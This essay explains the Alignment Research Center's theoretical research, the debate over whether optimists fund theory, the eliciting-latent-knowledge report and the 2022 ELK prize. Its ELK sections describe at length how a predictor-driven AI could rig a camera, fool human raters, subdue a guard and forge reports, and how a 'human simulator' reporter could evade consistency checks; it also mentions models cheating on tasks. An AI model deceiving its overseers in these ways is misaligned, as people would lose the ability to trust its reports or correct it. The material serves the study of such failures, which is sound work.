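# The Alignment Research Center's worst-case theory and the backers who paid for it

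## What claim is ARC's work supposed to contradict?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern neural networks instead of writing goals into them. Developers choose a signal they can compute, such as a score for good answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the score rises. A network can earn a high score by being honest and useful or by telling graders what they like to hear, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone. Alignment in this sense concerns what a system is trying to do, so a criminal's misuse of an obedient system is a separate problem.

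Most alignment research is empirical. Researchers train or test real models and measure how they behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. In automated auditing, one model tries to get a second to misbehave, for instance by faking an imminent shutdown, and a third judges the transcript. Arb Research, which surveys technical AI safety every year, estimated for 2025 that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff worked on improving models by optimising their output, and that most of the industry funded this work. The estimate is rough, since Arb spent about two hours on each entry in its survey.

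Theoretical alignment research works mainly by reasoning and proof. MATS, a ten-week fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, describes the aim of its theory track as "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models". The track includes agent foundations, which studies the decisions and goals of idealised agents without starting from any particular way of training a machine. One mentor asks when one reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another. An answer would hold for language models, people and machines nobody has designed yet.

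Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in learning theory, argued for the opposite approach, prosaic alignment, in November 2016. He called an artificial general intelligence "prosaic" if developers could build it with methods much like existing machine learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10%, which he thought was enough to make aligning such systems the natural priority. He argued that researchers could start at once because the training methods already existed, and that they would soon find out if alignment was easy for these systems. If it was impossible, the world needed to know early, because it would have to coordinate to avoid building them. The word "prosaic" describes the systems being studied, so researchers can work on prosaic alignment through experiments or theory.

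The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, chose to work on theory. Christiano founded it in 2021, having previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021). ARC gives its mission as "to align future machine learning systems with human interests". It expects that modern training methods would produce severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, though it allows that practitioners may adapt in time. One researcher proposes an algorithm and another looks for a way it could fail. They give up on it once they can tell any plausible story of how it eventually fails, so they can discard most proposals on paper. ARC admits that this approach may miss methods that would work because real models happen to have some convenient structure. Its current work is on predicting a network's behaviour from its weights, and doing so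 better than random sampling of the network's outputs. A researcher's personal account of the agenda (ARC, 2026) describes the hoped-for end product as an estimate of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, which developers could then train the model to lower. ARC also used to house ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities. That team is now a separate organisation called METR, and the theory group kept the ARC name.

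### Expecting today's methods and expecting success

A prosaic researcher expects methods like the current ones to lead to advanced AI. A tractability optimist thinks that methods we have, or can foresee, will more likely than not solve alignment. People easily confuse the two because both seem comfortable with the way AI is going, but a researcher can hold the first view without the second. Christiano already distinguished them in 2016. He took prosaic AI seriously, but wrote that he felt pessimistic about human prospects in a world where such systems grew powerful and nobody had learned to align them.

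Jan Leike holds both views. He led alignment work at OpenAI and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he expects incremental improvements to existing models to produce an automated alignment researcher as good as a human one, and he thinks it could work out how to align its more capable successors.

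His colleague Evan Hubinger works on the same kind of model and is far less comfortable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. He did not say that failure was more likely than success, so he is a weak example of a pessimist, but his worry shows that working with today's methods doesn't necessarily make a researcher confident. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long the best-known organization for agent foundations research, is a starker example. Christiano reported in 2016 that some of its researchers thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. That same year, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a technical agenda based on the possibility that future general AI would share many qualities with the machine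 learning of the time.

Clear examples of optimism without the prosaic forecast are harder to find. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject scenarios of sudden, runaway progress and expect people to stay in charge of AI much as they have with other technologies. They are only a partial example, because their confidence rests more on institutions and ordinary safeguards than on anyone giving a superhuman machine the right aims. Steven Byrnes holds neither belief. He expects advanced AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model, and in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) he described himself as much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose.

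Published risk estimates are a poor guide to who is an optimist, because they mix the technical question with several others. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) collected a range of them. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought safe AI was possible but did not expect companies to build it without regulation. Someone with Russell's view could believe that alignment is solvable and still give a high estimate of the risk. Christiano is also hard to classify. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach had better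 than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, but he could still think that several approaches together probably would.

### Why optimists are supposed to prefer experiments

ARC's work might contradict the claim that tractability optimists support only experimental alignment research. That claim has some basis in what optimists have written. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that a reader's estimate of the danger depends largely on prior beliefs and on whether the reader gives more weight to theory or to empirical evidence. The post sides with the optimists and predicts that iterative development will solve alignment. If the arguments for doom are mostly theoretical and the reasons for reassurance are mostly empirical, people who trust empirical evidence will tend to be optimistic and to fund experimental research.

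Leike gave the fullest early version of the case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote in 2022 while at OpenAI. He argued that conceptual insights stand "on shaky ground" unless a theorem or an experimental result supports them. Part of his complaint was that conceptual researchers rely for feedback mostly on the opinions of other researchers, who disagree about what counts as progress, whereas an experimenter with a working system and a rough measure of quality can try a change and see whether the measure improves. He also wanted to aim for something smaller than a complete solution, namely an AI just good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help people do the rest.

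That smaller goal gives an optimist a reason to leave theory unfunded even while believing that theory will be needed. If an automated researcher will be able to do the hard conceptual work in a few years, a human theorist's salary today buys little. This argument is only as good as the automation, and here too the optimists favor work that can be checked. In his *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith was most hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate by empirical feedback, formal methods or both. Leike's sentence from 2022 also makes an exception for mathematics. Both men distrust arguments that nothing can check, but they were not objecting to theorems, and a good deal of theoretical alignment research can be checked.

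Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made a similar case from a less hopeful starting point. It held that "empirically grounded safety research will have the most relevance and impact", because there are too many possible systems and failures to survey "from the armchair alone", and theorists can easily fix on problems that never arise. It still saw a place for theory. The company planned experiments for a range of scenarios, from one in which existing techniques nearly suffice to one in which alignment is essentially unsolvable. In the latter case, the experiments would supply the evidence for stopping. Since an organization can favor experiments without being optimistic, one should be careful about inferring a funder's hopes from its grants.

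Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a bolder claim in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023), which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. That September, Pope had also won a $50,000 first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for an argument that included no experiment of his own. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, he attacked the premises of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise while its values do not.

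Optimists now have more data, but they still qualify their optimism. Leike wrote in January 2026, "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment", and he based this on measurements. Anthropic's models had improved markedly on automated audits between May and November 2025, and modest targeted training had almost eliminated one worrying class of behaviour, harmful actions by models working as agents. But he also called this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He called aligning systems beyond human understanding "an unsolved problem". His team had spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress. The areas where he thought researchers could measure their progress were all experimental, though he did not argue there against paying for theory.

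Boaz Barak of OpenAI, Leike's former employer, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He wrote that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement was not keeping up with the rising stakes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further than either. He argued in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) that models caught cheating on tasks behave as if they know it is wrong and admit it when asked, which older theories of misalignment did not predict. Transformer reported that he then left his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

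Optimism about alignment also doesn't settle what continuing funders should support next. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano framed the value of alignment research as the share of the expected future that would be lost to misalignment, multiplied by how much extra effort would change that share. Optimism lowers the first number, but it doesn't show whether another theorist or another experimenter would make more difference to the second.

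### The claim in three strengths

The strongest form of the claim is that tractability optimists fund no theory at all. One clear grant for theory would refute it. Most optimists have not said this about themselves, and Anthropic explicitly disavowed it in 2023.

A milder form of the claim is that optimists fund little theory. A single grant cannot refute this, however large, because the claim is about the share of their funding that goes to theory. Attributing a low share to optimism also requires a comparison with pessimistic funders. If they spend just as little, optimism is not the explanation, and a foundation that receives few good proposals from theorists will spend little on theory whatever its staff believe. Arb's figure of 500 staff doesn't help here, because most of those people work for companies that need well-behaved products and would employ them under almost any view of the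 long-term risk.

The narrowest form of the claim is that optimists fund theory only if it is about real machine learning. A counterexample would have to come from agent foundations or something equally remote from training methods. But anyone who expects today's methods to produce advanced AI has a reason to prefer theory about those methods, even if they are pessimistic about the outcome. MIRI's 2016 agenda shows that a pessimistic institute could act on that reason. A funder's preference for such theory may therefore reflect an expectation about which methods will produce advanced AI, not optimism.

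### What a counterexample needs

ARC, or any other group, counts against the claim only if its work is theoretical, its backers are optimists, and those backers paid for the theory itself.

Whether work is theoretical depends on its method, not on whether it prepares for the worst case. Arb classes AI control as worst-case research, but AI control is largely engineering. It assumes that models are already working against their overseers and designs safeguards that would hold anyway. A theory group that runs an occasional experiment to check a formula is still a theory group. ARC expects its own work to combine theory and experiment in the long run, so whether a given grant funded theory depends on what ARC's researchers were doing in the years it covered.

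A backer counts only if they were optimistic about alignment when they paid, because people change their minds, as Dalrymple did. A low estimate of total risk is not enough to show optimism about alignment. Foundations are harder to classify, because their staff may disagree and the person who approved a grant may have left no record of their beliefs. A backer who expects alignment to succeed but funds theory as insurance still counts, because the claim is about what optimists support, not why they support it.

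The last condition is the easiest to overlook. ARC had an evaluations team as well as its theorists, so a grant to the whole organisation could have been meant mainly for evaluations. A donor might also have been backing Christiano, who was respected for helping to invent RLHF, without having much of a view on his research at ARC. A grant made specifically for the theoretical research, or made when ARC did nothing else, is much better evidence that the donor meant to fund the theory than other general support is.

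## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and why did the proposed solutions fail?

A trained model can contain information that never appears in its output. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge, usually shortened to ELK, is how to train the model to report that information truthfully, even where no person can check the answer. ARC's first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), came out in December 2021. It considers nine training methods for solving the problem and explains how each could fail, but describes no experiments. Mark Xu was Christiano's colleague at ARC, and Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy.

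### The vault

The running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. It has a camera and many sensors and moving parts. Nobody knows how to operate them well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI does it. The AI's main component is a predictor, a model that takes in what the camera shows and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate some of the forecast videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video should get a high rating, and carries it out.

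For this to work, people only have to recognise a good result, not understand the actions that led to it, but all they see is a video. One sequence of actions might trap the thief, and another might let the thief leave with the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it on its pedestal. The two videos look the same, so people give them the same rating, and the ratings do not steer the search away from the theft.

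Christiano and colleagues favoured having many independent sensors but did not want to depend on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that fools them all. If a guard walked in to look, it might even incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. The researchers also disliked owners having to install more and more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

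They wanted to ask the AI instead. To forecast what a rigged camera will show, the predictor has to account for the rigging, so its internal calculations must contain the information that the picture is false. This is what they meant by saying the model "knows" about the tampering. They imagined adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If people could trust the reporter, they could reject any plan for which the answer was no, without learning how the trick worked.

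### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching people's answers. They hope it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow. Christiano and his co-authors found this plausible at first, since the predictor already contains information about what is happening and the reporter might simply learn to translate it, but they then looked for a case in which the method would fail.

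Their test case assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person's net is coarser and might have one variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

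A reporter called the direct translator converts the values the predictor has already computed into the person's variables, so it reports what people should believe given what the predictor has worked out. To locate the diamond, it finds the points in space that contain the diamond and checks which of the person's categories they fall into. A reporter called the human simulator uses only the actions and the video and ignores the predictor's other values. It runs inference in the person's net and gives the answer a person would reach after watching the video.

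Suppose developers train the reporter on a million scenes that people have labelled correctly, and measure its loss as the share of answers that differ from the labels. In every scene, what people believe is also what happened, so the translator and the simulator both have a loss of zero. Adding ten million more scenes of the same kind would not change this. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language essay on the problem, likewise argues that a million cases of a safe diamond cannot separate "the diamond is safe" from "humans think the diamond is safe".

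Suppose that in a hundred scenes a thief has stolen the diamond and left the camera showing a picture of it. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the translator answers no every time and the simulator answers yes. Developers most need correct answers in these scenes, but adding them to the training set would not help, because the people who label them would believe the picture and mark the diamond as present. With those labels, the translator would make 100 errors in 1,000,100 answers, a loss of about 0.01%, while the simulator's loss would still be zero, so training would favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

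Labelling mistakes are therefore dangerous, but Christiano and colleagues did not treat them as the main difficulty. They thought developers could remove most of them, for instance by penalising an answer only when another was clearly better, or by having an AI critic point out reasons for doubt so that people could decline to judge. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would do equally well in training, and nobody could say which one would result from gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights to lower its loss.

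### The builder and the breaker

ARC found the tie between the reporters through its practice of proposing a method and then looking for a way it could fail. The 2021 report describes this practice as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder may challenge the breaker's account by demanding more detail and looking for contradictions. If the account holds up, the builder has to propose something new.

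The breaker's failure story must be logically consistent and physically possible, but it does not have to be likely. But the model must understand the question, its answer must be plainly wrong, and the predictor must contain the information that shows the answer is wrong. The clearest evidence that the predictor has this information is that it correctly forecasts the consequences of an event that the reporter denies. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs away makes a good counterexample, but one who replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond.

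"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but suggests that a capable network would probably reason in a similar way at least some of the time, alongside much else. ARC saw no reason why a method that failed on the simple version should succeed on the messy one, and reported that similar counterexamples had worked in every other simple test case it tried. This is a reasonable assumption for someone who wants to discard bad ideas quickly, but it is still a guess about networks that experiments could overturn.

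The game is open to outsiders. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* applied it to other researchers' ideas, such as having an AI design new sensors to expose tampering. The center's *ELK prize results* reported 197 entries to a contest held in early 2022.

### Better labels

Because viewers can label only what they see, the builder next proposes giving the labelling to someone who knows more. A trusted operator runs the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and knows what really happened, having planned it. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. A viewer thinks to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulated this viewer would now lose points, while the direct translator would not.

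The breaker replies with a better simulator, which imitates a viewer patient enough to check all hundred flaws. This simulator matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the trick, so the translator again has no advantage. Then the stronger AI attacks the camera through some property of transistors that no human understands. No check based on human knowledge would reveal the attack, so the simulator answers that all is well.

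The builder could respond by giving people more knowledge. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI use other AIs as assistants. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, assistants help people evaluate a hard task by breaking it into smaller ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and effective. People could then learn the physics behind the attack, plan similar attacks and label them correctly.

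The counterexample is that people may need far more computation to learn what the predictor knows than it took to train the predictor. Gradient descent adjusted the predictor's weights until its forecasts improved, and nobody had to understand any of the steps, whereas people and their assistants learn by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that would take only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, because otherwise somebody would be tempted to build the unsafe one. Within that limit, people can't learn everything the predictor knows, and a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible will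 fail on the things that human doesn't understand. A developer who was willing to use all the computation needed would avoid this counterexample, so it depends on an assumption about competition as well as one about machine learning.

The last proposal of this kind, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to improve people's own picture of the world. It searches over possible changes to that picture, and a model predicts how well people would forecast the video if they adopted each one. The search keeps the change that gives the best forecasts, with some allowance for how believable people find it. People then use the improved picture to operate the vault and label scenes. This could close the gap in efficiency. But the picture that forecasts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people can use it only to forecast the video.

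### Ontology identification

An ontology here is the set of things and categories that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the problem of working out how an AI's ontology corresponds to a human one, and every attempt to improve the labels had led back to this problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

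Christiano and colleagues compared the situation to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code and a video of ourselves walking around, people might match parts of the code to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once somebody found it. They thought this gave some reason for hope, but they wanted to describe how people would recognise the right match for every possible model, and they could not.

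*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that researchers at MIRI had been interested in the problem long before ARC and deserved much of the credit. ARC's version was narrower, because it dealt only with plain facts such as sensor tampering and only with models trained by gradient descent. It also assumed less about what was inside the model. An AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects illustrates how an AI's concepts might differ from ours, but ARC did not expect the mismatch to be so clean. It could also imagine an AI that forecast society using principles that did not mention individual people. ARC worried most about a mismatch too messy to describe as a set of abstractions, and noted that large language models already contained a good deal of computation that nobody could interpret.

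They were very unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this covered, and said it could be 50% or 5%. Much of the rest comes from what they called learned optimization. A predictor might run its own learning process while making a forecast, and the product of that process would have latent knowledge too. The reporter would then have to solve a small ELK problem inside the large one. Their ideas for this were tentative, and they put the problem aside until they could handle the simpler case.

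### Penalties on the reporter

Since the labels could not break the tie, the builder turned to what the reporters look like inside. Training can minimise a sum instead of the loss alone:

total = loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures some feature of the reporter, such as its size, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters have the same loss, training should select the one with the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

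A penalty that worked would also make labelling errors less dangerous. If the translator's penalty is smaller by d, it has the lower total as long as its extra loss stays below λ × d. With λ at 0.1 and d at 0.01, the translator would still have the lower total with almost 1,000 wrong labels in a million scenes, so the hundred scenes with the rigged camera would no longer be enough to outweigh its smaller penalty.

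**Complexity.** The translator may end up more complex than the simulator, even though it only has to record where each human concept appears in the predictor. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, but that model has a fixed size. The translation can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor becomes larger and stranger.

The paper works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three short rules. An imaginary predictor tracks every cell, while imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 and talk about objects that they recognise by size and movement. To translate, a reporter must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so the reporter's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The humans' rules of thumb grow more slowly. Suppose, to simplify, that the human model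 always takes a million bits to write down and the translation takes one bit per cell. The penalty then selects the translator while the objects have fewer than a million cells in total, and the simulator once they have more.

A penalty on computation time might favor the translator, which can look up an answer in work the predictor has already done, while the simulator must run inference through the entire human model to answer even one question. The breaker responds by making the predictor enormous again, with perhaps ten trillion variables, so that the translator must consult a great many of them even for a simple question. If the training scenes require only inference that is easy for a human, the simulator takes less time and the penalty favors it instead.

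Making the scenes harder does not automatically help. An encrypted message would defeat the predictor as well as a simulator, so the translator would have nothing to look up. The builder needs problems that are hard for somebody reasoning from the video and easy for somebody who knows what happened. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out a dataset of such problems, and they considered this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

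The builder can penalize the reporter for the computation behind every value it reads, as well as for its own computation. This favors the translator, because the predictor works out what happens in the room before it works out what the camera shows, and the simulator needs the video. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because what people will believe depends on it.

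The breaker responds with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that no clue can reach it, then steals the diamond only if the rigging works. At the moment of the rigging, nobody can yet tell whether the diamond will be stolen, but people are already certain to think it is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is, so in this case it answers early and wrongly. Training can produce such a reporter if the shortcut ever saves computation on the training scenes.

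**Compressing the predictor.** A direct translator works with only one predictor and produces gibberish if that predictor's variables are rearranged, while a simulator works with any predictor that forecasts video. The builder can therefore penalise a reporter according to how many different predictors it gives plausible answers with. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to testing a Chinese interpreter by secretly playing a recording in Klingon. An interpreter who translates it as smoothly as ever has been making things up.

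This is better justified than the trick suggests. A translator shows how the predictor's variables relate to human concepts, so anyone who already has a model of human thinking could use the translator to describe the predictor more briefly. The same parameters then help both to answer questions and to describe the predictor. If the saving is large enough, the predictor and translator together take fewer parameters than the predictor and simulator together, even when the translator is the longer reporter on its own.

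The breaker defeats the penalty with a simulator that has memorised its own predictor. The simulator makes a quick spot check before answering and gives nonsense if anything looks different from the predictor it memorised, so it works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. Memorising a predictor takes parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. In the Game of Life, a few rules govern any number of cells, so a predictor can be short to write down and still hard to translate. The argument is not conclusive, because a real predictor also needs to know what kinds of people and objects the world is likely to contain, which takes a lot of description. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves the question partly open.

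**Consistency checks.** A simulator gives the most convincing answer for each scene separately, so comparing its answers across scenes might expose it. Suppose some plans repeatedly read one spot in the vault's computer memory. People notice this but don't think it matters, while the predictor has learned that the repeated reads help corrupt the camera. For these plans, it puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance that the vault really stops the thief at 1%, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the videos.

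People who do not know the trick would put the chances of tampering and of a successful defence at 1% each. Shown a video in which the diamond looks safe, they would find the two about equally likely. The simulator copies them, so over all these plans it reports tampering 25% of the time and a safe diamond 25% of the time. It hardly ever reports both, although two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. In the simulator's answers, tampering and success seem to exclude each other, and developers could penalise this strange pattern.

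To escape, a bad reporter would have to adjust its answers until the pattern disappeared, and there was some reason to hope that this would be too hard. In the theory of computation, a questioner can verify far more by examining two provers separately than by examining one, because neither knows what the other was asked and they cannot easily keep false answers consistent. Comparing scenes might make lying similarly hard for a dishonest reporter, so that answering honestly would be easiest.

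The breaker replies that the reporter may not need the full predictor to cheat. It has to identify where people are wrong, and a model only twice the size of the human model might be enough to find most of those errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, the reporter can run the double-sized model many times and still use less computation than a translator. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought a better consistency check might exist.

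They had other ideas with no clear counterexamples, mostly because these were vaguer. One was to use consistency to shorten the translator. The reporter would store a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, instead of a full definition in terms of quarks. It would then search the predictor for whatever fits those facts. The difficulty is stopping this search from finding the human simulator, which fits human beliefs very well.

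The idea that excited ARC most was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor contains a structure that matches the world, while a simulator's are consistent because it searched for a story that people would accept. Telling these apart requires an account of what a "reason" for a model's behaviour is, which ARC admitted it did not have. A good part of its later work tries to supply one.

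### Why ARC asked only for straightforward answers

ARC limited the problem to questions that already make sense to the person asking and that have a clear answer for anyone who understands what happened. For example, Bob tells Alice that the capital of France is Paris. If a tiny machine has replaced part of Bob's brain and produced that word, "he learned it in school" is plainly the wrong explanation, and a solution to ELK ought to reveal this. If Alice asks for a random number and a machine nudges one of Bob's neurons so that he picks seven, a solution may attribute the choice to chance, because the machine has not displaced any better explanation that people have for such a choice.

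In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano claimed that solving even the most straightforward cases "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI". He reasoned that people do not have to settle every question about the future now. They need AI systems that keep them safe and leave them free to grow wiser, so that they can settle the harder questions later. Whether people are alive, healthy and free to think is usually a straightforward question, and something has already gone wrong if it becomes a borderline one.

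The 2021 report sketched how an AI might act on this. A person compares the versions of themselves that might exist tomorrow, using facts such as whether each one has eaten and is unhurt, and chooses the one they would most trust to decide. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The AI then takes the actions it predicts the last person in the chain would approve of. The AI does not need to know that person's opinions in detail, since almost anyone would want to have been kept safe and to have resources.

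Manipulation is the weak point. An advertisement could slowly turn somebody into an enthusiast for paperclips without anything looking wrong on any single day, even if the AI answered every straightforward question truthfully. The paper proposed comparing the many advertisements the person might equally well have watched and discounting the one that leads to a love of paperclips, since almost none of the others do. It said this would need much more work. In its recent account of its agenda, ARC reports spending very little time on what an AI should be aligned to, and the researcher who wrote the account considers this the most neglected part of the programme.

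Nate Soares of MIRI raised a broader objection, which *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* reprints. He expected an AI's abilities to leap suddenly, and doubted that the leap would come from gradient descent. The AI's concepts might then change so quickly that the reporter could no longer read them. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system, and developers would have to ask what was keeping it honest. The 2021 report does little to answer this objection, because its methods act on knowledge that gradient descent put into the predictor, and it offers only rough hopes for models that learn or optimise internally. However, Soares's objection depends on the leap, and has much less force if abilities keep growing through ordinary training.

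### What makes this worst-case research, and what it may miss

A solution had to work however gradient descent shaped the predictor, so the breaker could use thieves of unlimited patience and predictors a trillion times the size of a human's model of the world. ARC worried that a method suited to human-level systems would fail soon after AI passed that level, leaving too little time to find another. It thought that optimists about alignment were implicitly hoping either that ELK would turn out to be easy in practice, or that developers could make do with weaker AIs whose work people can check, and have those AIs solve the rest. Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher relies on the second hope.

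*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not dismiss either hope, and this is its main concession. None of its counterexamples shows that training would actually produce the human simulator. Training on easy questions, the first idea for which the breaker found a counterexample, might work perfectly well on real models. Experimenters have since tried to find out by building models with known faults, as in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*.

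"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that if ARC were handed a powerful AI with no time to prepare, it would use many of the methods the paper rejects. It would train a variety of reporters with different penalties and different data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. ARC argued that a faulty reporter will most likely err by telling people what they already believe, so a single alarm deserves attention even when every other reporter disagrees. This no longer holds if training has pushed any of the reporters towards raising alarms or towards disagreeing for its own sake. ARC expected the whole collection of methods to fail for large models that optimise internally.

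The method can also let a bad strategy through, because critics can test it only against the stories they think of. ARC regarded a strategy that survived the game as ready for testing, not as proved safe. The game also has no formal definition of knowledge, so the players decide case by case whether the predictor "really knew" something. In 2021 they could do this without much argument because every failure was so blatant. ARC did not expect a formal definition until somebody had solved the problem.

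They also did not know whether a solution existed. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook. By April 2022, after about nine months on the problem, Xu put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at about one in three. He thought they had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but they had found no basic reason why the problem should be impossible.

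## What did the 2022 prize contest produce?

In January 2022, while Christiano and Xu were still working on ELK themselves, ARC began paying other people to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had described so far. A proposal could earn $5,000 without solving ELK if the breaker would need to add something new to its story to defeat it. ARC reserved the $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

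Each entry had to handle all the known counterexamples at once. A strategy that worked for the 2021 report's enormous predictors also had to handle tampering that no later action would expose. ARC could post a popular idea in the comments with a counterexample, and later entries had to handle that one too. It doubted that better training data would be enough, and told entrants they would probably have to penalise something about the reporter's internal structure. ARC first planned to judge entries until the end of January, with the option of stopping early. After a reader of *Prizes for ELK proposals* objected that this made it risky to start, ARC moved the deadline to 15 February.

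ARC said it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and to "get into ARC's headspace". Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy and sat on ARC's board, wrote more bluntly in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. Christiano and Xu were ARC's only researchers. In early 2022 ARC advertised for one or two more in *ARC is hiring!*, at $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and asked above all for people who enjoyed inventing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Xu suggested that someone with a degree in mathematics or computer science who was new to alignment would be a pretty good fit for the field if they had a decent proposal after about thirty hours, with only ten of those spent on the proposal itself.

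### The money

By 14 January ARC had 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, and its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announced $70,000 in prizes. It gives the number of winners as eight but lists only seven people, with Jacob Hilton appearing twice. Sam Marks won the most, $20,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. These totals almost certainly include the first round, since Marks, Hilton and three other early winners are among the people ARC credited at the end. If so, ARC gave prizes to 16% of entries and some money to 28%. Excluding honourable mentions, the average prize was about $7,800. ARC had also given $11,000 to four people for ideas they put forward before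 the contest opened. Two of those awards, of $3,000 and $2,000, fit neither of the final categories, so ARC probably paid them in addition to the $274,000.

David Dalrymple, who received $5,000 of that earlier money, thought a comment by Scott Viteri had doubled his chance of having his idea. In the discussion under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he said he had suggested giving a quarter of the prize to Viteri, and he believed ARC had done so.

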